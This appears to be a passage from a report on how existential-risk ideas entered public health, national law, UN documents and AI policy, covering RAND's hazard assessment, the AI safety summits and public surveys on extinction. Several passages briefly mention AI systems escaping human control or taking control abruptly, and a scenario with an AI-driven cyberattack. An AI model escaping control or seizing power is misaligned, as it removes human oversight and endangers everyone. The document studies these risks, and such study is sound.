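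The shared language hides the most disagreement about equity. People who want to maximise total future value care in principle only about the total amount of good, not how health is distributed. Health equity requires particular attention to the people who are worst off, even when helping others would produce more good. Armitage is right that most catastrophes would hit the poor hardest. That is a good reason to prevent a famine or a pandemic, but not to prioritise preventing extinction, because extinction would kill everyone.

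Public health and existential risk reduction often require the same spending on pandemics. In 2014 only a third of countries reported meeting the International Health Regulations, the agreed minimum for detecting and controlling outbreaks. The countries with the largest gaps tend to be poor. Paying for laboratories and nurses there would reduce an injustice and make it more likely that someone notices a new disease in time. The two aims differ on shelters for a few survivors, which would do nothing for the people outside.

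Money is the most immediate obstacle. Britain objected to a single WHO study partly because of its cost. Armitage struggled to fund the publication of his paper, because *BMJ Global Health* charges authors to publish and neither of his universities would pay. In an appeal on Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects, he asked for the discounted fee of £1,790 and wrote that the journal would not publish the paper without it. The field's large donors could pay for papers and perhaps for pilot projects, but not for national health systems, so a serious programme would have to compete for funding with cancer wards and vaccination.

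### What a health ministry would do differently

A ministry that accepted Armitage's case would not need to start from nothing, since most governments already include pandemics in their national risk registers. It would mainly prepare for worse ones. Most of these measures follow from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's proposals and from the work on mirror life:

- It would plan for an outbreak so severe that the people who run power stations, water works and food deliveries stayed at home. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest small trials in advance, such as paying companies that keep essential services going for a year without their staff catching influenza.
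- It would spend less of its budget on products for one known disease and more on tests, vaccines and treatments that people could quickly adapt to an unfamiliar one.
- It would refuse to fund attempts to create mirror bacteria, and help to decide which related research should continue.
- It would work out how hospitals could function for months without reliable electricity or imported medicines, whether the cause was a war, an eruption or a cyberattack.
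- It would press its government to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2017 the treaty's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

The ministry would have a narrower job on AI. It could protect hospitals from attack, study the effects of unemployment and advise on biological misuse. It would have to rely on other parts of government to judge whether a system might escape human control.

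None of this requires cutting routine care. The clinics that vaccinate children and treat tuberculosis are often where an unusual illness first appears, so closing them to pay for catastrophe planning would make a catastrophe more likely. For other measures, the ministry could ask whether each one would be worth its cost to people alive today. Better outbreak detection easily passes that test, but a shelter for a few hundred survivors does not.

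## National laws, risk registers and United Nations documents

In December 2022 the United States Congress put the phrase "existential risk" into law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a short part of that year's defence bill, required the government to assess the worst dangers facing humanity and to plan how Americans would get food, water and shelter after a catastrophe. Other governments and the United Nations have adopted some of the field's vocabulary, but mostly in reports and speeches that don't oblige anyone to act.

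### The American law

Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This leaves out Bostrom's and Ord's wider idea of lost potential, so a permanent world dictatorship would not be an existential risk under American law. It could still be a global catastrophic risk, which covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The law sets no minimum death toll, and an official could reasonably argue that COVID-19 qualified.

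The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", with a lower threshold. A threat qualifies if it could significantly harm civilisation or cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". An earlier version of the bill covered only worldwide harm to civilisation and human extinction. Under the final wording, a threat to the American electricity grid could count even if it had little effect on the rest of the world.

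The Act sets three main tasks:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report on these risks by 23 December 2023 and every ten years after that. The U.S. Code requires it to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall in the next decade.
- The department must add an annex on catastrophic incidents to the federal government's main emergency plans, explaining how it would meet people's basic needs.
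- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which belongs to the department, must test the annex in an exercise.

The annex must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments can barely function, and the armed forces can give little help. Few official plans assume conditions this severe, and many researchers in the field would probably regard the annex as the most useful part of the Act. But the annex has no deadline, and the later deadlines depend on its completion. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must hold the exercise within a year of the annex being ready, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

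The Act lists sixteen groups of officials to consult, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the director of the Geological Survey, but gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Act itself provides no money.

### What RAND found

The department assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Pielke (2024) writes in *Global Existential Risks* that the assessment came out around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline.

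In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues examined six hazards and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade because of human activity.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence | Next decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could leave humanity disempowered | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
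| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Possible human extinction | Geological record and observations of nearby objects | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; possible extinction | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
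| Climate change | 2 °C of warming is likely; over 4 °C has a chance below 1% | Deaths, damaged ecosystems and slower economic growth | Robust near-term temperature forecasts; uncertain tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour makes them more likely | Mass illness and death, with severe economic disruption | Strong for natural pandemics; little for engineered ones | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption every 15,000 years or so | Damaged ecosystems, then deaths and social instability | Clear that they happen; limited on when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |

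Willis and colleagues measured catastrophe by deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people but brought organised society to a halt could therefore count as a catastrophe. These criteria include some of what the legal definition of existential risk had excluded.

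They had low confidence in claims about how a disaster might lead to collapse or extinction, or about whether humanity would recover from a collapse. They had medium confidence in what is known about recovery from past catastrophes, and high confidence that extinction would be permanent.

RAND gave two reasons for not centring the assessment on probabilities. First, the evidence for several hazards is very thin, and asking experts for numbers would not fix that when they understand the danger poorly. Second, comparing the hazards by probability would be misleading because the numbers come from such different kinds of evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but the chance of a nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders haven't made yet.

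Willis and colleagues described how each catastrophe might unfold step by step, and noted which steps people understood and where people could intervene. This is a good way to find useful measures. For example, a severe solar storm could destroy electrical equipment that takes a long time to replace, so a government could keep spare transformers, install controls that shut down the grid when a storm warning is issued, or store more food.

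The approach is less helpful to a budget office choosing between telescopes and vaccine factories. It also seems to leave part of the law unfulfilled. The Act allows estimates for individual threats to be left out where they would not be credible, but it makes no such exception for the total risk over 30 years, and the summary of RAND's assessment gives no total. Some parts of the total are easy to calculate, such as the chance of a supereruption in 30 years, which is about 1 in 500 at RAND's rate, but there is no comparable basis for calculating the risk from AI.

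The assessment recommends planning for hazards where the evidence is adequate and paying for research where it isn't. This is sensible administrative advice, but it nearly reverses Ord's priorities, because the hazards that make up most of his total risk estimate have the weakest evidence. RAND partly allows for this by also advising governments to adapt their planning to uncertainty that research can't remove.

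### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no public record that FEMA has written the annex or held the exercise, though governments don't publish all such plans. The agency has had other problems to deal with. In January 2025, President Trump set up a council to review it and, at about the same time, dismissed every member of its existing advisory council, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). News reports described disputes over a proposal to cut half the staff.

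The new council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. The recommendations highlighted by the Congressional Research Service mostly concern familiar disasters and address questions such as when the president should declare an emergency, how to pay for rebuilding and how to price flood insurance. In 2025, a House committee passed a bill to overhaul FEMA, but it still hadn't had a floor vote as of July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*).

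Cameron Hamilton became FEMA's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term on 10 August 2026, according to Frank's *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (2026). In November, Hamilton told a House panel that he wanted significant changes but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

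National policy has meanwhile moved away from the Act's approach. In March 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* gave states, local governments and individuals more responsibility for preparedness. It also directed officials to move away from "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as a loss of power, and to develop within 240 days a National Risk Register quantifying the risks to American infrastructure.

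Those 240 days ended in November 2025. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) appeared the following June, about a year after its own deadline, and still described the register as a future project. The strategy calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It does not mention the 2022 Act, nuclear war or pandemics, and it discusses AI mainly as something for Americans to build and use.

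Parts of the strategy fit the field's concerns quite well. It criticizes existing policy for dealing with isolated emergencies instead of systemic disruption, and it reserves federal help for events that no state can manage alone, which would include any global catastrophe. But it relies on the states to handle much more themselves, whereas the Act's annex must plan for state governments that have largely stopped working. Officials can plan for both situations, but only if they take the second seriously enough to include it in their written plans.

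The Act remains in force. The next report to Congress is due in December 2033.

### Britain's risk register

British planners rely on a classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. A House of Lords committee examined the system after COVID-19 and published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The report criticised the assessment for looking only two years ahead and recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government did not create that office, but it established a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office. It also extended the assessment's time horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for deliberate attacks.

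The register's five-year horizon is still short for rare disasters. At RAND's rate, the chance of a supereruption is about 1 in 3,000 over five years and 1 in 150 over a century. The register's lowest likelihood band covers everything below 1 in 500, so a supereruption falls in that band over five years but would not over a century.

The scale for deaths has a similar problem. Its top band begins at just over 1,000, so a severe heatwave and a nuclear winter could get the same score. That works well enough for a register meant to prepare Britain for floods and terrorist attacks, but it doesn't help identify which disasters could end civilisation.

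Britain's older binding law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them. It does not use the vocabulary of existential risk studies, but it obliges far more people to do practical work than the American Act does.

### New Zealand and Australia

Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a public health professor at Otago, have spent years pressing New Zealand to plan for global catastrophes. They argue that national risk assessments should include such catastrophes, look further ahead and involve the public more. Their work on nuclear war illustrates why. New Zealand's farms depend on imported fuel, so a war that stopped the tankers could leave the country unable to harvest crops or move food, even though it grows more than enough for its people and is far from any likely target.

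New Zealand studied the effects of nuclear war in the 1980s, but its preparedness has since declined. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, write that official planning concentrates on earthquakes, volcanoes and severe space weather. They propose a national strategy for the worst cases and a dedicated agency, possibly shared with Australia.

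They also surveyed 1,012 adults in 2024. Two-thirds wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60 per cent wanted a body to monitor and report on the risks. Between 8 and 15 per cent were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support didn't differ much between left and right, but it was higher among people who trusted scientists. The results are good evidence that planning would not be unpopular, but weaker evidence that people would pay for it, because agreeing with a plan in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying and two of the three researchers had already been calling for a plan.

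The main event in Australia so far is a lecture that Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio and a former economics professor, gave at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. The Australian Treasury published it as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh had written a book on existential risk in 2021, and he thanks Ord and Singer in the acknowledgements for their comments on the lecture. It is unusual for a serving minister to devote a whole lecture to extinction and argue that it belongs at the centre of economics.

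Leigh's argument adds a term to the usual formula for social welfare:

*W* = E[∫ exp(−*ρt*) × *u*(*cₜ*) × *Sₜ* d*t*].

Here *u*(*cₜ*) is the welfare people get from consumption at time *t*, *ρ* is the discount rate, and E averages over possible futures. The survival term *Sₜ* is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers consumption for a few years, but extinction reduces all later welfare to zero. Leigh therefore wants governments to assess how any powerful new technology changes the yearly chance of extinction, as well as how it changes growth and jobs. If a country doubled its output but also doubled the risk of extinction, its national accounts would greatly overstate the benefit.

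The lecture gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction alone, a mistake that Cremer and Kemp had found in the press. More importantly for policy, Leigh announced no law or spending and made no other commitment on the government's behalf. He cited Jones's calculation that large sums would be justified, but said that his aim was "not to advocate a single policy". He advised Australia to specialise in a few areas, such as biosecurity or testing AI systems. The speech may help other politicians take the subject seriously.

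### How the wording changed at the United Nations

The UN under Secretary-General António Guterres has used the phrase "existential risk" more readily than most governments. The table shows the wording in four documents.

| Document | What it says about these risks | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Our Common Agenda*, September 2021 | Calls for work to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" | Proposals by the Secretary-General |
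| *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, 2023 | Asks which known hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe | Briefing note by the UN disaster risk office and the International Science Council |
| Pact for the Future, September 2024 | Warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make" | General Assembly resolution; a political commitment, not a treaty |
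| Global Risk Report 2024, released in July 2025 | Ranks 28 "global risks" | Survey of opinion |

*Our Common Agenda* was written during the pandemic, and Guterres wanted the UN to be ready for any global crisis, including one nobody had predicted. The report proposed regular global risk reports and an "emergency platform" that would bring governments and organisations together in a crisis.

The 2023 briefing note, which researchers from the Cambridge centre helped to write, made the idea easier for disaster officials to use. It started from a catalogue of about 300 hazards that the two organisations had already agreed on, and covered how some of them could escalate through connected systems. This approach is close to the work on vulnerability and amplification, and it requires no theory of humanity's potential.

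The Pact for the Future is politically more important than the other documents because governments themselves adopted the phrase in it. But its remedies are modest compared with the danger it describes. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the Pact's Action 54 on "complex global shocks" led mainly to a promise that the UN would write standard operating procedures for its own staff by December 2025. The binding international rules, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, mostly cover one hazard each and long predate the field's influence.

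Extinction was no longer the organising idea by the time of the first Global Risk Report. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries rated risks including new pandemics, misinformation and mass migration. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, they thought 11 risks were both very important and poorly prepared for, including AI, biological risks and loss of biodiversity. The first response Guterres promised was a team to deal with the effects of misinformation on the UN's own work.

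The UN promised a second report by December 2026 and released it early, on 15 September. This time 1,300 people in 155 countries took part. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon people expected each risk, with 36 per cent expecting it within a year and 76 per cent within seven years. The UN summary still ranks failure to act on climate change as the most important risk, so allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a republished UN News story, is a little misleading in reporting that war now tops the experts' list of fears.

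Respondents considered international institutions least ready for technological risks. Xinhua reported that AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness, a cybersecurity breakdown 26th and a geoengineering disaster 27th.

The two reports are useful for showing what people worry about, but they can't show how large the risks are. The perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics fell more between the surveys than that of any other risk on the list, and the United Nations connects this to attention shifting six years after COVID-19. The danger from pathogens had not obviously fallen, and RAND had concluded in 2024 that it was rising. A government that followed the survey would prepare for pandemics just after one and then lose interest, as governments usually have.

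### Why governments do so little

Leigh's lecture gives several reasons why governments underinvest in preventing catastrophes, and the national examples support most of them. One is that elections are frequent. Australia and New Zealand hold them at least about every three years, so if a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, a government has roughly a 3 per cent chance of facing one before the next election. Otherwise, its spending on prevention has no visible result by then. People who aren't born yet also can't reward it with their votes.

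Free-riding is a bigger problem for small countries than for large ones. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package of measures would cost up to $400 billion and be worth $646 billion to Americans. Australia has about a twelfth as many people, so the same reduction in risk would be worth about $54 billion to Australians. An Australian government would not pay for the package alone, and would do better to wait for the United States to pay for it.

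This explains why there is too little prevention, but not why New Zealand lacks a plan for running its farms without imported fuel, since almost all the benefit of such a plan would go to New Zealanders. Boyd and Wilson's proposals are therefore a fairly clean test of political will, and the survey suggests that public hostility isn't the obstacle.

Part of the problem is that governments divide responsibility by hazard. Health departments deal with pandemics, defence ministries with nuclear war and geologists with volcanoes. This usually works, because the people who understand a hazard should be the ones trying to prevent it. It works less well for consequences that several hazards share. Neither a defence ministry nor a geological survey would normally fund ways to produce food without much sunlight, and an agriculture ministry is busy with this year's harvest. The American Act tried to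 solve this by putting one department in charge of coordination, but without money or authority, that department can't make the others change their plans.

Officials also prefer to deal with dangers that have a record of harm. Australian Treasury figures in Leigh's lecture, taken from a study of terrorism, show that 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. Leigh thinks the attackers were limited more by skill than by determination, and that new technology may be removing that limit. He may well be right, but with so few recorded deaths, a finance ministry will find it easy to spend the money on something else.

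### Survival as a security matter

Advocates have often tried to overcome this indifference by calling survival a matter of security, which gets more attention and money than disaster planning. Ord's phrase "existential security" is an example. In a 2023 article of the same name, the political scientists Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry argue that advocates have not thought enough about the politics that come with this language.

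One criticism of treating existential risk as a security issue draws on the theory of securitisation, which scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. The theory holds that leaders who present something as a threat to survival are also asking for permission to break the usual rules. If the public accepts the claim, the issue moves from ordinary debate to soldiers, intelligence agencies and emergency committees. Ordinary security policy protects a state whose citizens may be able to remove its government, but humanity has no government, so in practice the most powerful states would decide what its security required. They could then present their own interests as everyone's, even to people they had harmed.

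The political scientist Nathan Sears had argued the opposite, that governments have paid too little attention to humanity's security and too much to their own. In 2020 he proposed a security framework centred on the survival of humanity instead of the state, and his later research asked why great powers so seldom treat dangers to everyone as security problems. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both understood what atomic weapons could do, but they failed to agree on international control because each feared the other more than the weapons. Security policy also includes arms control and inspections, which are not emergency rule.

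So far the evidence supports Sears on the immediate problem. Governments that speak of existential risk have mostly written reports. The American Act passed as part of a defence bill, but it gave the Secretary very few powers, and no emergency powers. Nobody has used the Pact for the Future to suspend rights.

Hobson and Corry have a stronger case about whose security ends up mattering. The goal of the White House strategy is to prevent any adversary or hazard from holding America at risk, and it considers other countries mostly as allies, suppliers or rivals. The strategy shows how easily a government can discuss catastrophe entirely in terms of its own power, but it doesn't prove that the field's ideas lead to nationalism, because it didn't grow out of them.

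Secrecy is a more everyday problem. Britain's full risk assessment is classified, so outside scientists can't properly check its assumptions, and citizens see only the shorter public register. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of how to disable the power grid would help an attacker. It is harder to justify for volcanoes and natural pandemics, which don't involve an attacker.

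## How the framing entered AI policy and public debate

AI is the hazard that brought the vocabulary of existential risk studies to the public. One reason is that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let people see for themselves what AI systems could do. Another is that the heads of the leading AI companies said in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, while they were still competing to build it.

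### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning that asked the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Experts on pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

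The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In their announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they aimed to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming eccentric.

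The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It also mentions extinction rather than existential risk, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended, so nobody had to accept a theory of humanity's potential. But the signatories adopted the field's central idea, that very different catastrophes belong in one class. The press release's headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", a claim about size that the sentence doesn't make.

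Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September (ANSA, 2023). In the same speech, von der Leyen (2023) proposed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the whole sentence in a speech on 26 October (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). But he also said that this was not a risk "people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. The warning had persuaded his government to fund research, which is easier than restricting an industry. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

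### Bletchley and the later summits

A week later, 28 countries and the European Union sent representatives to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both took part. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the participants agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. The declaration doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction". "Catastrophic" was presumably easier to agree on because it also covers harms such as a severe cyberattack.

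The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records the practical results. The countries supported a scientific report, led by Bengio, on advanced AI. Some countries and the companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Participants discussed stronger measures, such as requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before deploying it, but left them for later summits.

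The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, continued this work but made innovation and inclusivity equal priorities with safety. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The change was much clearer in Paris in February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment. The American vice-president J. D. Vance told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. India, which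 hosted the next meeting in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit and emphasised economic development.

Governments kept studying severe risks. Britain's institute still tests models, and Bengio's group still publishes its report. But officials now had reasons to do this work that didn't depend on the risk of extinction. A finance ministry that doubts AI will ever escape human control still has reason to worry about cyberattacks.

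### Autumn 2026

The risk of extinction from AI returned to the news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month described a surge of public attention. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered current models low-risk but personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

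By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, and had called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio published an essay urging staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that the two men wanted to measure progress by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but objected that this measure would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes a model capable.

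When Altman signed the 2023 sentence, he was asking only that the risk of extinction from AI be made a priority. The 2026 proposal describes a mechanism, so people can debate whether it would work. It is still only a proposal, and competitors who agree to slow down may face legal problems. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

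### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who study the harm AI already does were unhappy with the 2023 statement. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of technologists dominate the discussion. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, scholars concerned with the global South add that rich countries' fears about the future can leave them "ignorant of actual suffering", citing disinformation in Kenya that predates today's language models.

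In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to *Nature*, Huw Price (2023), a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Anyone who wants to dismiss a warning of extinction therefore needs very strong evidence. This is a fair answer to people who would ignore the risk altogether, but a regulator can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between extinction and biased software. Price wants the same community to work on both.

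Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They found little evidence that the talk has any of these effects. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

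They accept that some trade-offs may exist, since cleaning biased data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their examples show that politicians haven't forgotten present harms, but not whether politicians would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The best direct evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

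Each experiment randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions: one group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

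Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. In the third, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

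One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence of distraction, but it leaves some doubt.

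These experiments can't settle whether a focus on extinction draws institutions' attention away from present harms. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but a legislative committee has limited hours and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would need to track committee time, grants and enforcement over several years.

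Sunak had promised that Britain's AI institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, but when the government renamed it in 2025, it said the institute would no longer focus on bias. The institute's work was therefore narrowed at the expense of one present harm. It is hard to blame this on talk of extinction, however, because the government's stated reason was national security and the new priorities included crimes that people already commit with AI.

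### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to join the two concerns. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

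Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a related argument before ChatGPT appeared, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). In their account, existing AI could be what Ord calls a "risk factor", something that, like a war between great powers, makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. AI could do this by intensifying rivalry between states or spreading so much false information that governments could not respond to a crisis. Kasirzadeh goes further by treating the build-up of such harms as a route to catastrophe in itself.

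Kasirzadeh illustrates the route with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have made it hard to know what to believe, and constant surveillance discourages people from objecting. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

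In Kasirzadeh's analysis, the harms make each other worse. A blackout is worse when markets are already unstable, and false rumours do more damage during a blackout. Avin, Arnscheidt and their colleagues apply the same reasoning to other hazards, with the same weakness. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. But COVID-19 showed that a crisis can spread quickly, not that it can be permanent. The scenario is more convincing as a path to global catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

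Kasirzadeh proposes different oversight for decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, a central body would oversee advanced AI development, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share what they learn, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. If accumulative risks can lead to extinction, somebody who cares only about extinction would have a reason to support work on disinformation and surveillance.

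This reconciliation is only partial, though. If an algorithm unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person has suffered an injustice even if the refusal contributes nothing to the collapse of civilisation. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications. Critics such as Timnit Gebru would probably say that harms without them still deserve attention, but a programme that ranked social harms by their contribution to collapse would put many of them last.

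### What the public believes about extinction

Shulman and Thornley's figures on how few people consider extinction uniquely bad come from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019). Schubert and his colleagues adapted Parfit's comparison by asking people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Those who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

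The table shows the share of participants who chose the second step, meaning they found extinction uniquely bad. The British experiment had 1,251 people and the American one had 855, divided among five versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe kills people; no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
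| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people concentrate on the immediate victims, who are nearly as numerous in the smaller catastrophe as in extinction. People think more about the species when the victims are zebras. The sterilisation result is less certain because the difference among American participants was not statistically significant. Among people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

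The last row shows that many people accept Parfit's conclusion if told that the future will be wonderful, but not that they expect such a future. In a separate survey, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

A newer set of studies measures how likely people think extinction is and how much they want governments to do about it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) used four American samples of 185, 251, 568 and 1,000 people and a Chinese sample of 143. They collected the answers between July 2022 and March 2024, so the answers predate the 2026 revival.

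In the three samples that answered the question, between 66 and 70 per cent of people said that extinction within the next century would be bad. Fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The median estimate of the likelihood of extinction this century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but the difference was not statistically significant. The American figure is close to the 6 per cent that experts gave in the Persuasion Tournament. The match may be partly a coincidence, because many people struggle with probabilities and the wording of such questions can greatly change their answers.

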